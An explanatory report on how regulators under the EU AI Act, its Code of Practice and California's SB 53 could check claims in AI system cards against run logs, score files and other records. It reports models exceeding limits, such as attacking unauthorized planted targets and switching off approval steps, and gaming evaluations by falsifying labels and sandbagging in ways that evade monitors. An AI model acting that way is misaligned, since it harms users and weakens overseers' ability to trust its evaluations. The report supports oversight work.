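# Checking AI safety reports after release: record-keeping duties and regulators' requests for information

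## What safety reports claim, who can check them, and with what

In a safety report, the developer of an AI model, meaning the company that trains and releases it, states how it tested the model, what risks remain and why it considers the release acceptable. The best-known form is the system card, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies publish when a model comes out and which can be as long as a short book. Developers started publishing these reports voluntarily, but laws now support the practice in several places. The European Union has its AI Act, along with a voluntary Code of Practice that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply. California has SB 53, a 2025 statute, and New York and Illinois have their own laws.

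A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models, while a safety report covers one model and usually measures it against the framework. Companies that have signed the EU's Code give the European Commission a fuller report, the Model Report, of which the public sees at most a summary. Californian law uses the term "transparency report", but a developer can include the required contents in a system card, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The largest companies must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. These requirements do not include publishing the test records themselves.

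### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is a typical recent safety report. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 with the release of Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore matters a good deal whether the card is accurate. OpenAI makes claims in it about what the model can do, how it behaves, how well the safeguards hold, and what the company did internally, such as encrypting its checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights).

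OpenAI claims, for example, that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare them, OpenAI collected 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It gave both models each conversation up to the last turn and had them write that turn anew, while another language model simulated the responses of the tools they called. OpenAI's own monitor then judged the models' written reasoning and graded the behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra drew 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol drew 73, a reduction of 53 percent.

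An outsider can check the arithmetic behind the reported 53 percent reduction but very little else, because the tasks are internal company work and OpenAI describes only a handful of the flagged cases. If the monitor missed twenty of Astra's cases and none of Sol's, the reduction would be only 26 percent. There is some reason to suspect such a gap, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its reasoning, which is the material the monitor judged. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not carry over to ordinary coding work, though someone with the transcripts could check.

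Even OpenAI's own statements are hard to reconcile. After an incident at the company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models had taken seriously misaligned actions, OpenAI built a test that gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and plants an easier, unauthorized target nearby. In the card, OpenAI reports that at maximum reasoning effort Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 48 percent for Sol on what appears to be the same test, without stating the reasoning effort. Different settings may well explain the gap, and the records of the runs would show whether they do.

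Some claims are easier to check. HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions, is public, so anyone with access to Astra can run it and compare the results. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a change log, which corrects one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. Safety reports do therefore contain accidental errors, some of them trivial. Tests that bear on severe risk are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI built many of them itself and ran several on the model without the public product's safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot switch off.

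OpenAI let some outside groups test Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested and because the testing time was short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Astra through simulated hacking challenges. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both groups made their own measurements rather than checking OpenAI's numbers against its records.

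### The regulators and the developers they cover

In the EU, checking safety reports is the job of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on these models, and it does so through the AI Office, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives incident reports and confidential summaries of some risk assessments. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to one million dollars per violation. State authorities in New York and Illinois are responsible for those states' laws. SB 53 does not provide for an independent auditor. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by outside assessors, according to the Future of Privacy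 Forum's *California's SB 53*. An early version of SB 53 also required audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

Whether the rules cover a model depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In the EU, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports. The Commission can also designate a model below the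 threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test for severe risks, mitigate them and report on them, in addition to providing the documentation required for other general-purpose models.

SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company above that threshold is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside the Californian law.

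Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, as defined by revenue, must also publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments, and the chapter's civil penalties apply only to them. A company with a very large model but revenue below the threshold could therefore break the rule on false statements and face no penalty under the chapter.

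Outsiders struggle to check whether the law covers a developer, because the developer knows how much compute it used and everyone else has to estimate it. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above California's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The legislature seems to have recognized the problem, since the state's Department of Technology must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered when it recommends each year whether to update the definitions.

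The laws take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives three dates for the EU. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

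| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for developers of general-purpose models, starting with new releases |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 in California |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties, including with fines |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Astra came out a month after the Commission's powers took effect. The developer of a model that reached the EU market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply, however widely people use it now.

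### Keeping, sending and demanding records

Accounts of these laws often fail to distinguish between a duty to keep records, a duty to send them to an authority, and the authority's power to demand them. All three are distinct from a duty to publish, which serves the public.

The EU has rules for keeping records, sending them to the regulator and answering its requests for information. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep their model documentation for at least ten years after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must also send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and a Model Report before release, whether or not anyone asks. The Commission's power to request information comes from the Act itself, so it also covers developers who never signed the Code. Mishcon de Reya's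 *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* gives the text of that power, which lets the Commission request the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, or any additional information needed to assess compliance. A separate provision, Article 92, lets the Commission evaluate a model directly, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*.

Each instrument has a gap that the others may or may not fill. The power to demand information is legally broad, but it covers only what the developer still has. If no rule required a company to keep its test transcripts and it deleted them, the regulator will get an explanation instead. A duty to keep records is of little use alone, because a company can hold a complete archive for ten years without anyone outside being entitled to open it. When a developer sends the regulator a Model Report, the regulator has something to examine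 immediately, but the developer wrote it, so it is initially a longer and more candid set of claims to check.

SB 53 relies almost entirely on developers publishing documents and sending information to the state. The only records it requires them to keep are the passages they redact from those published documents, for five years. The chapter that sets these duties does not let OES or the Attorney General demand test records, so an Attorney General who doubted a figure in a system card would have to use general powers outside the chapter or rely on an insider. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it.

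### Whether the developer met its duties, and whether the sentence is true

A regulator with the records can ask whether the developer met its duties and, separately, whether a particular published sentence is true. The answers can differ. Astra's first HealthBench scores were wrong, yet SB 53's ban on false statements would hardly cover them, since the ban concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. A company could also publish only accurate numbers and still breach its duties by submitting its Model Report late or skipping an assessment it promised in its framework.

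The duties can also be undemanding. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53 lets the company choose the standards and methods in its framework, then requires it to follow them. A developer with a lax framework can therefore comply fully while telling readers little about the risk.

The Commission may request information to assess whether a developer has complied with its duties. In that assessment, an untrue sentence in a public system card matters mainly as a sign of another problem, such as poor testing or the same error in the Model Report. California's SB 53 comes closer to making the truth of the sentence itself a legal question. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban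 does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer reported zero attacks on a test like OpenAI's planted-target test, but its logs showed several. The ban probably covers this subject, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If the error came from a grading fault that even a careful team would have missed, the reported result would be false, but the company would have broken no rule.

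A true statement can also mislead. OpenAI cautions in the card that Astra's zero, which comes from two planted services in unusually hard exercises, does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, and AISI's simulated runs support that caution. A developer that published the zero without the caution or AISI's result would be making an accurate but quite possibly misleading statement. To decide either case, the Attorney General would need the transcripts and grades of the test runs to learn what happened, and the drafts and internal messages from before publication to learn what the company knew.

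## Turning a published claim into a list of records

A regulator checking a system card will find it easier to start from one doubtful sentence and work out which records would confirm or refute it. If it demands every transcript, grade, draft and message behind the whole card, it will get more than it can read.

A sentence in a safety report often combines several statements: that a test took place in a certain way, that it gave a certain number, that the number belongs to the model on sale, and that it means something about risk. Some important sentences have no single test behind them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, give the example of OpenAI calling Astra its "most aligned model". Five questions help to take such sentences apart:

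1. Did the developer run the test as it describes?
2. Did it report the number correctly?
3. Did it test the model that it released?
4. Was the elicitation strong enough, meaning did the testers try hard enough to bring out the most the model can do?
5. Does the result support the conclusion?

### The record behind each question

The run log, which holds the inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings of every run, shows whether a test took place as described. Developers sometimes get these descriptions wrong. Six days after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it changed "a 1M token limit" in one passage to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words, that a model reads and writes, so the model had more room to work than Anthropic first reported. The log of a single run longer than a million tokens would have revealed the mistake.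 The log doesn't show how much a description may leave out. Few developers would list every retry and timeout, so someone has to decide which omissions matter.

To check the number, a regulator needs the score file, which lists the result of each run, and the grader, meaning the program, model or person that scored the outputs. Anyone with the score file can redo the sum, but checking whether the grader marked the runs correctly takes longer. *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's blog review of the system card, reports that GPT-5.5 showed a rise in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI suggested that false positives might explain the rise and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replies that a company without time to investigate has to assume the worst. A developer also has more reason to look for grading faults behind a bad score than behind a good one, and the grader's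 revision history would show whether it looked for both. Even then, reviewers could disagree about what counts as overconfident.

To check that the released model is the one that was tested, a regulator needs the checkpoint identifier in each run log and the release notes, which should name the checkpoint that customers received. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. A regulator could confirm that quickly by comparing identifiers. But Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so the regulator would also need the settings of the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

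A company's safeguards can run in one part of its systems and be missing from another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path where an earlier model, Mythos Preview, ran for roughly two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

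Developers sometimes use tests of one product to cover another. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it saw a particular reason, because Pro is the same underlying model using far more computing power. Mowshowitz accepts this in most cases. The two products' identifiers would match, but whether the extra computing power changes a particular danger is a matter of judgement.

The records of elicitation include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and, above all, the attempts that the testers discarded. The settings alone can change a result a great deal. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic workplace applications, the model caused misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized transactions, 18.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to 8.0 percent when OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Users get that policy by default, but a developer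 that reported only the lower rate would publish a true figure and understate how often the model causes these outcomes without the policy.

No archive can show what a better attempt would have found, and the model may hold back. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to sandbag, seemed able to do so in ways that evaded monitors built to detect it. The log of such a run could look much like the log of a genuine failure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, so the problem may be growing.

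A regulator needs the internal decision memo, including drafts and objections, to see how a developer got from a result to a conclusion. In Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to tell strong models apart) and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but the simulated people were just as artificial when earlier models scored lower. The memos would show whether Anthropic discounted those scores too.

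A regulator can also find every number correct and still reject the conclusion. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. It considered a survey of how staff used the model to be weak evidence, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The raw survey answers would not resolve that objection. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic has since also cited internal measures of research speed and testing by METR, which had findings consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

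### A number from the Astra card

OpenAI states in the Astra system card that "GPT-6 Astra has 53% fewer severity level 3 actions" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim comes from the comparison of the two models on past coding tasks of OpenAI staff. The table breaks the claim into parts, including two that OpenAI leaves implicit.

| Part of the claim | Record needed | What a contradiction would look like |
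|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra" | Checkpoint identifier in each run log; release notes | The runs used an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released |
| Fewer than Sol, on the same tasks | Task list, system prompts, reasoning effort and software version for both models | Sol ran at a different reasoning effort, or some tasks have a run from only one model |
| "53%" | Score file with one row per task and model; the script that counted the flags | A recount gives 45 flags for Astra instead of 34 |
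| "severity level 3" | The monitor's instructions and version; its rating of every run | OpenAI changed the monitor's instructions after rating Sol and before rating Astra |
| "actions" | Full transcripts with reasoning and tool calls | Astra deletes cloud data without asking and the monitor raises no flag |
| Implied: the test was realistic enough to bring out misbehavior | Realism checks; settings and discarded versions of the simulator; labels for remarks about being tested | Astra repeatedly holds back after remarking that the task looks like a test |
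| Implied: Astra is better aligned than Sol | Decision memo, drafts and the other results available at the time | The memo cites an unfavorable result that OpenAI left out of the card |

The claim refers to "actions", but OpenAI counted flags from its monitor, which may raise mistaken flags and miss harmful actions. OpenAI also appears to have run each model under its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The 53 percent would then reflect the prompts as well as the models, and a regulator would need both prompts to tell whether the models or the prompts made the difference.

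OpenAI published some evidence on realism. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the simulated version of a task and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, where a perfect imitation would reach 50 percent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks (about 5,200), against 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, but unstated awareness might, and transcripts are poor evidence on that.

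Even with every record in the table, people could disagree about what a reasonable user would strongly object to, which is part of the standard for level 3. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix and merge code, and Astra switched off the approval step for each of the helper's actions. Some engineers would be alarmed by that and others would not mind. The comparison depends more on whether the monitor treated similar behavior by Sol the same way, which reviewers could test by regrading cases without knowing which model produced them.

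OpenAI cautions that this test's results are mostly useful as a signal about risk inside the company, because customers use the model differently. It bases its broader conclusion that Astra is better aligned on other tests as well, so a regulator checking that conclusion would have to make a similar list of records for each of them.

### A verdict that risk is "low"

In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. No run log exists for this claim, because no test measures overall risk. Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report, which supports the conclusion with an argument made up of eight numbered claims.

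Some of the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) can be checked against records. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Tests of whether a model can complete a hidden task under monitoring provide direct evidence about this, and their logs could be inconsistent with what Anthropic reports about them. The claim that safeguards would probably mitigate certain harms depends partly on how well the company's monitoring works, so a regulator could ask for the monitoring evaluations. Anthropic also claims that its threat modeling is sufficient. Records could show which dangers its staff considered, but could hardly show that they had considered them all.

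How the claims combine is harder to check. Anthropic argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Of its four supporting arguments, two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons, but they add up to much less if they all depend on the model not having noticed that it was being tested. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment, and no log shows how independent the arguments are.

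The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* rewrites Anthropic's reasoning as a sum of risks from different types of misalignment, each a product of several terms. For severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, the post lists one term as "very low", one as "somewhat low" and one as not mentioned. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means 0.1 to 1 percent, "somewhat low" means 10 to 30 percent, and the missing term is 1. The product is then between 0.01 and 0.3 percent, so the same wording is consistent with a thirtyfold range of risk. A regulator could ask which numbers, if any, Anthropic's staff had in mind.

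Anthropic's risk rating has also changed. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and still rated the overall risk "very low". It said the errors did not pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. In July, its card for Claude Opus 5 also described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". The August report raised the rating to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating.

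If much the same arguments can support either of two verdicts, a regulator will not find a log that proves Anthropic's verdict false. It can check whether the company applied its own definitions consistently, whether the facts under each claim are true, and whether anyone inside objected. To go further, it needs people to read the same evidence and form their own view. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when two teams reviewed its pilot risk report. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they published without waiting for consensus. Such reviews can show that a verdict is poorly argued, which is a weaker finding than showing that it is false.

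### Misleading with accurate numbers

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate numbers by choosing which comparisons to publish. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's 217-page safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He considers the results on sycophancy, or flattering users, the clearest case. Google does not appear to have answered him publicly. A grid with every model's score on every test would show whether he is right, and a memo on the choice of comparisons might give an innocent reason, such as Google never having run an older model on a newer test. OpenAI did publish an unfavorable comparison in the Astra card, reporting that flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra than with Sol, although flags fell overall.

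Test results that are accurate for an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the released model. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI calls representative. The log of training steps between that version and the released one would show what changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change could affect deception. The version of the older model used in a comparison can also change. OpenAI warns that its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. A reader who compares two system cards may therefore mistake a change in the older model, or in the test, for progress in the new one.

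A percentage also depends on what the developer counts. In the first version of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, Anthropic charted scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It also stated that it had trained only on the public training questions, but the training data had included the public test questions too. Scores on questions from the training data reveal little about how a model handles new ones. Anthropic corrected both points in the card's change log, replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, and stated that it had not trained on that set. Comparing the list of training data with the list of test questions would have revealed the overlap.

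Sometimes the threshold changes while the score stays the same. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic applied a new description of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help people seeking such weapons. The new wording covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls strictly harder to meet. He notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the card and a revision in the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it chose the new wording because rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Dated versions of the policy would show when the wording changed, and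 the memo would show whether the staff already had the model's results by then.

Failed runs that a developer leaves out may be the hardest omission to notice from the published text. They can greatly change the result of a test like OpenAI's, which makes repeated attempts to jailbreak a model (talk it out of its restrictions) and passes it only if it resists every attempt in a series. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the model resists all 20 attempts about 36 percent of the time, and all 10 attempts about 60 percent of the time. A team that wrongly discarded half the attempts as technical failures would therefore report a much safer model, even if its records of the remaining runs were accurate. To find this, a regulator would compare the number of runs that the computing system started with the number in the score file, and ask why each missing run was left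 out.

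## The file the EU requires developers to keep

The EU requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a file on it, which consists mainly of descriptions the developer writes. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice expressly requires anyone to keep complete run logs, score files or checkpoints. The closest requirement is the Code's rule about samples of test inputs and outputs, which applies only to companies that have accepted its safety chapter.

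### The Act's own requirements

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires a developer to draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date. The documentation has to include the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The AI Office and national authorities can request it, but the developer does not have to send it to them unasked or publish it.

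Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file. Section 1 applies to every general-purpose model and covers its intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also covers the design choices behind the training, the origin and filtering of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The compute figure would help the AI Office decide whether a model falls under the presumption of systemic risk, but the rest is of little use for checking a safety claim. Article 53 mentions evaluation results for every model, but the annex gives details on recording them only in Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk.

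Section 2 requires the developer to add a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe in detail how it organized adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards), how it adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning, and the system architecture, including how the software components feed into each other.

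Section 2 may add little to a good system card. For its comparison of Astra and Sol, for example, OpenAI could meet the requirement by explaining where the coding tasks came from, how its monitor graded them and how many flags each model received. It has already published most of that. The AI Office might learn more about the grading criteria, but it could not recount the flags.

Article 55 sets further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not define what documenting a test involves. A complete archive of transcripts would surely count, and a written account of the attacks that the testers tried and how the model responded probably would too.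 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that those requests, sent in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of these models.

Some developers of open-source models do not have to draw up technical documentation. They are exempt if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and even an exempt developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. A company that publishes the weights of a very powerful model therefore has to keep the same file as OpenAI. The AI Office could download an exempt model's weights and run its own tests,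 but it might find no record of what the developer had tested.

### How long the file has to last

Article 53 does not set a retention period for the developer. The only one in the Act's rules on general-purpose models is in Article 54, and it applies to the developer's EU representative. A company from outside the EU must appoint this representative by written mandate before it places a model on the EU market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*. It must also be able to verify that the developer has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, which can require access to a wide range of internal documents (Friedl, 2025). The representative could therefore serve as an outside check,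 but the developer chooses it, and the ten-year duty covers the documentation, not everything the representative looked at.

An American company that has refused to sign the Code must therefore arrange for a copy of the file to be kept in Europe for ten years, while these articles set no fixed period for a European company that has refused. The legislature could have set one, as it did for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some software for screening job applicants. Article 18 requires the makers of those systems to keep technical documentation themselves for ten years.

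A developer that withdraws its model probably still has to keep the documentation, at least for a while afterwards, though no court appears to have decided the point. The developer might argue that it no longer has anything to keep up to date, but the Commission could answer that the documentation is meant to be available on request, which is impossible if the developer has destroyed it.

The phrase "keep up-to-date" creates another difficulty, because a developer can update a file by overwriting it, and a regulator checking a claim the company made on release day needs the file as it stood then. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (AGORA, 2025) requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. Article 53 places no matching duty on non-signatories, and it is unclear whether their representatives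 must keep every version or only the latest.

The drafters of the Code lengthened the period after the third draft, which would have had signatories to the safety chapter keep technical documentation for twelve months after retiring a model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). For a model withdrawn after two years, that would have meant three years of records instead of ten. The change makes a large practical difference because companies now replace their leading models within months.

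### What signatories document for every model

The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that covers roughly the same information as Section 1 of the annex. Signatories may record this information in another format. The form is mainly useful for showing which information is for the AI Office, which is for national authorities and which is for companies that build products on the model.

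Signatories must also check the quality and integrity of the documentation and protect it from "unintended alterations". This wording covers corrupted files and careless edits, but not clearly an employee who deliberately rewrites an awkward passage. The duty to keep earlier versions would preserve the original in that case, if the company followed it. The chapter encourages, but does not require, signatories to follow established technical standards for record-keeping. When the AI Office requests information, signatories must supply it in its most up-to-date form, so an official who wants the release-day version should ask for it specifically.

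### The Model Report

The Code covers Section 2 of the annex in its chapter on safety and security, not in its transparency chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The most useful to a regulator is the commitment to produce a Model Report, because the AI Office receives the report without having to ask.

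The signatory's report must describe the model versions being released, explain how their safeguards and risks differ, and include the system prompt. This would help with models such as Claude Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards. The report must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margin allowed, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A regulator can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. For example, if a company justified a release by saying that only vetted customers could use the model's full hacking abilities, and then opened them to everyone, the AI Office could tell without test logs that the justification no longer held.

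Measure 7.3's requirements on evaluations are much more specific than Annex XI's. Signatories must report all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a policy on when to ask for approval. If that test was relevant to a systemic risk, OpenAI would have to report both rates of misaligned outcomes, not just the lower one.

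"All results" could mean a score for every run or only the totals. If OpenAI gave the AI Office one row per task for the Astra comparison, officials could recount the flags and see which tasks produced them, whereas the two totals would only let them repeat the division. The wording would support a request for the rows, but a signatory could reasonably claim that providing the totals was enough.

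Signatories must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test documentation. The AI Office could therefore wait about three weeks after release for the test evidence. If Astra reached the EU market on 3 September 2026, the longest permitted delay would have ended on 24 September.

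A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for instance by a serious incident or by signs that the risk assessment was inaccurate. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

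An update must reach the AI Office within five business days of being "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures. A slow approval process therefore postpones the deadline, although the company must complete the update within a reasonable time. Each update carries a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office has its own copies, so it can compare versions without relying on the developer's archive. Smaller companies may provide less detail.

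### Samples of test runs

Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can be single answers or trajectories (the sequence of steps an agent took). Signatories must also supply any particular trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, signatories must provide a "sufficiently large number" of them.

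An official can judge from as few as five transcripts whether the tasks looked realistic and whether the grader's verdicts made sense. A small random sample is unlikely to contain rare misbehavior, though. Sol drew 73 flags on 54,218 tasks, so a random sample of five would almost certainly include none of the flagged tasks. The rule on particular trajectories is meant to cover such cases, but the developer initially decides which of them matter. The developer also draws the random samples itself, and the Code doesn't specify how it should prove that they were random.

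A signatory can supply more samples later only if it has kept the runs, but the Code does not state how long it must be able to supply them. The AI Office could argue that a promise to supply transcripts on request implies a duty to keep them, and signatories have accepted that the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory could reply that Measure 10.1 lists what it must keep for ten years and that transcripts are not on the list. The AI Office has the stronger case while the model is on sale, since otherwise a company could avoid the promise by deleting its runs on release day. Its case weakens once the model has been off the market for several years.

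The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that they give consistent results when repeated with the same data, code and test conditions. A signatory can show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of its evaluation data, code and computing environment, or through other evidence, such as a successful peer review. An exact rerun also needs the same checkpoint, which the Code does not require signatories to keep. Their duty to secure a model's weights ends when they publish or securely delete the weights, so the drafters evidently expected some deletion. One of the listed security measures is an internal registry of every place where unreleased weights are stored. A regulator could use it to find out which copies still exist.

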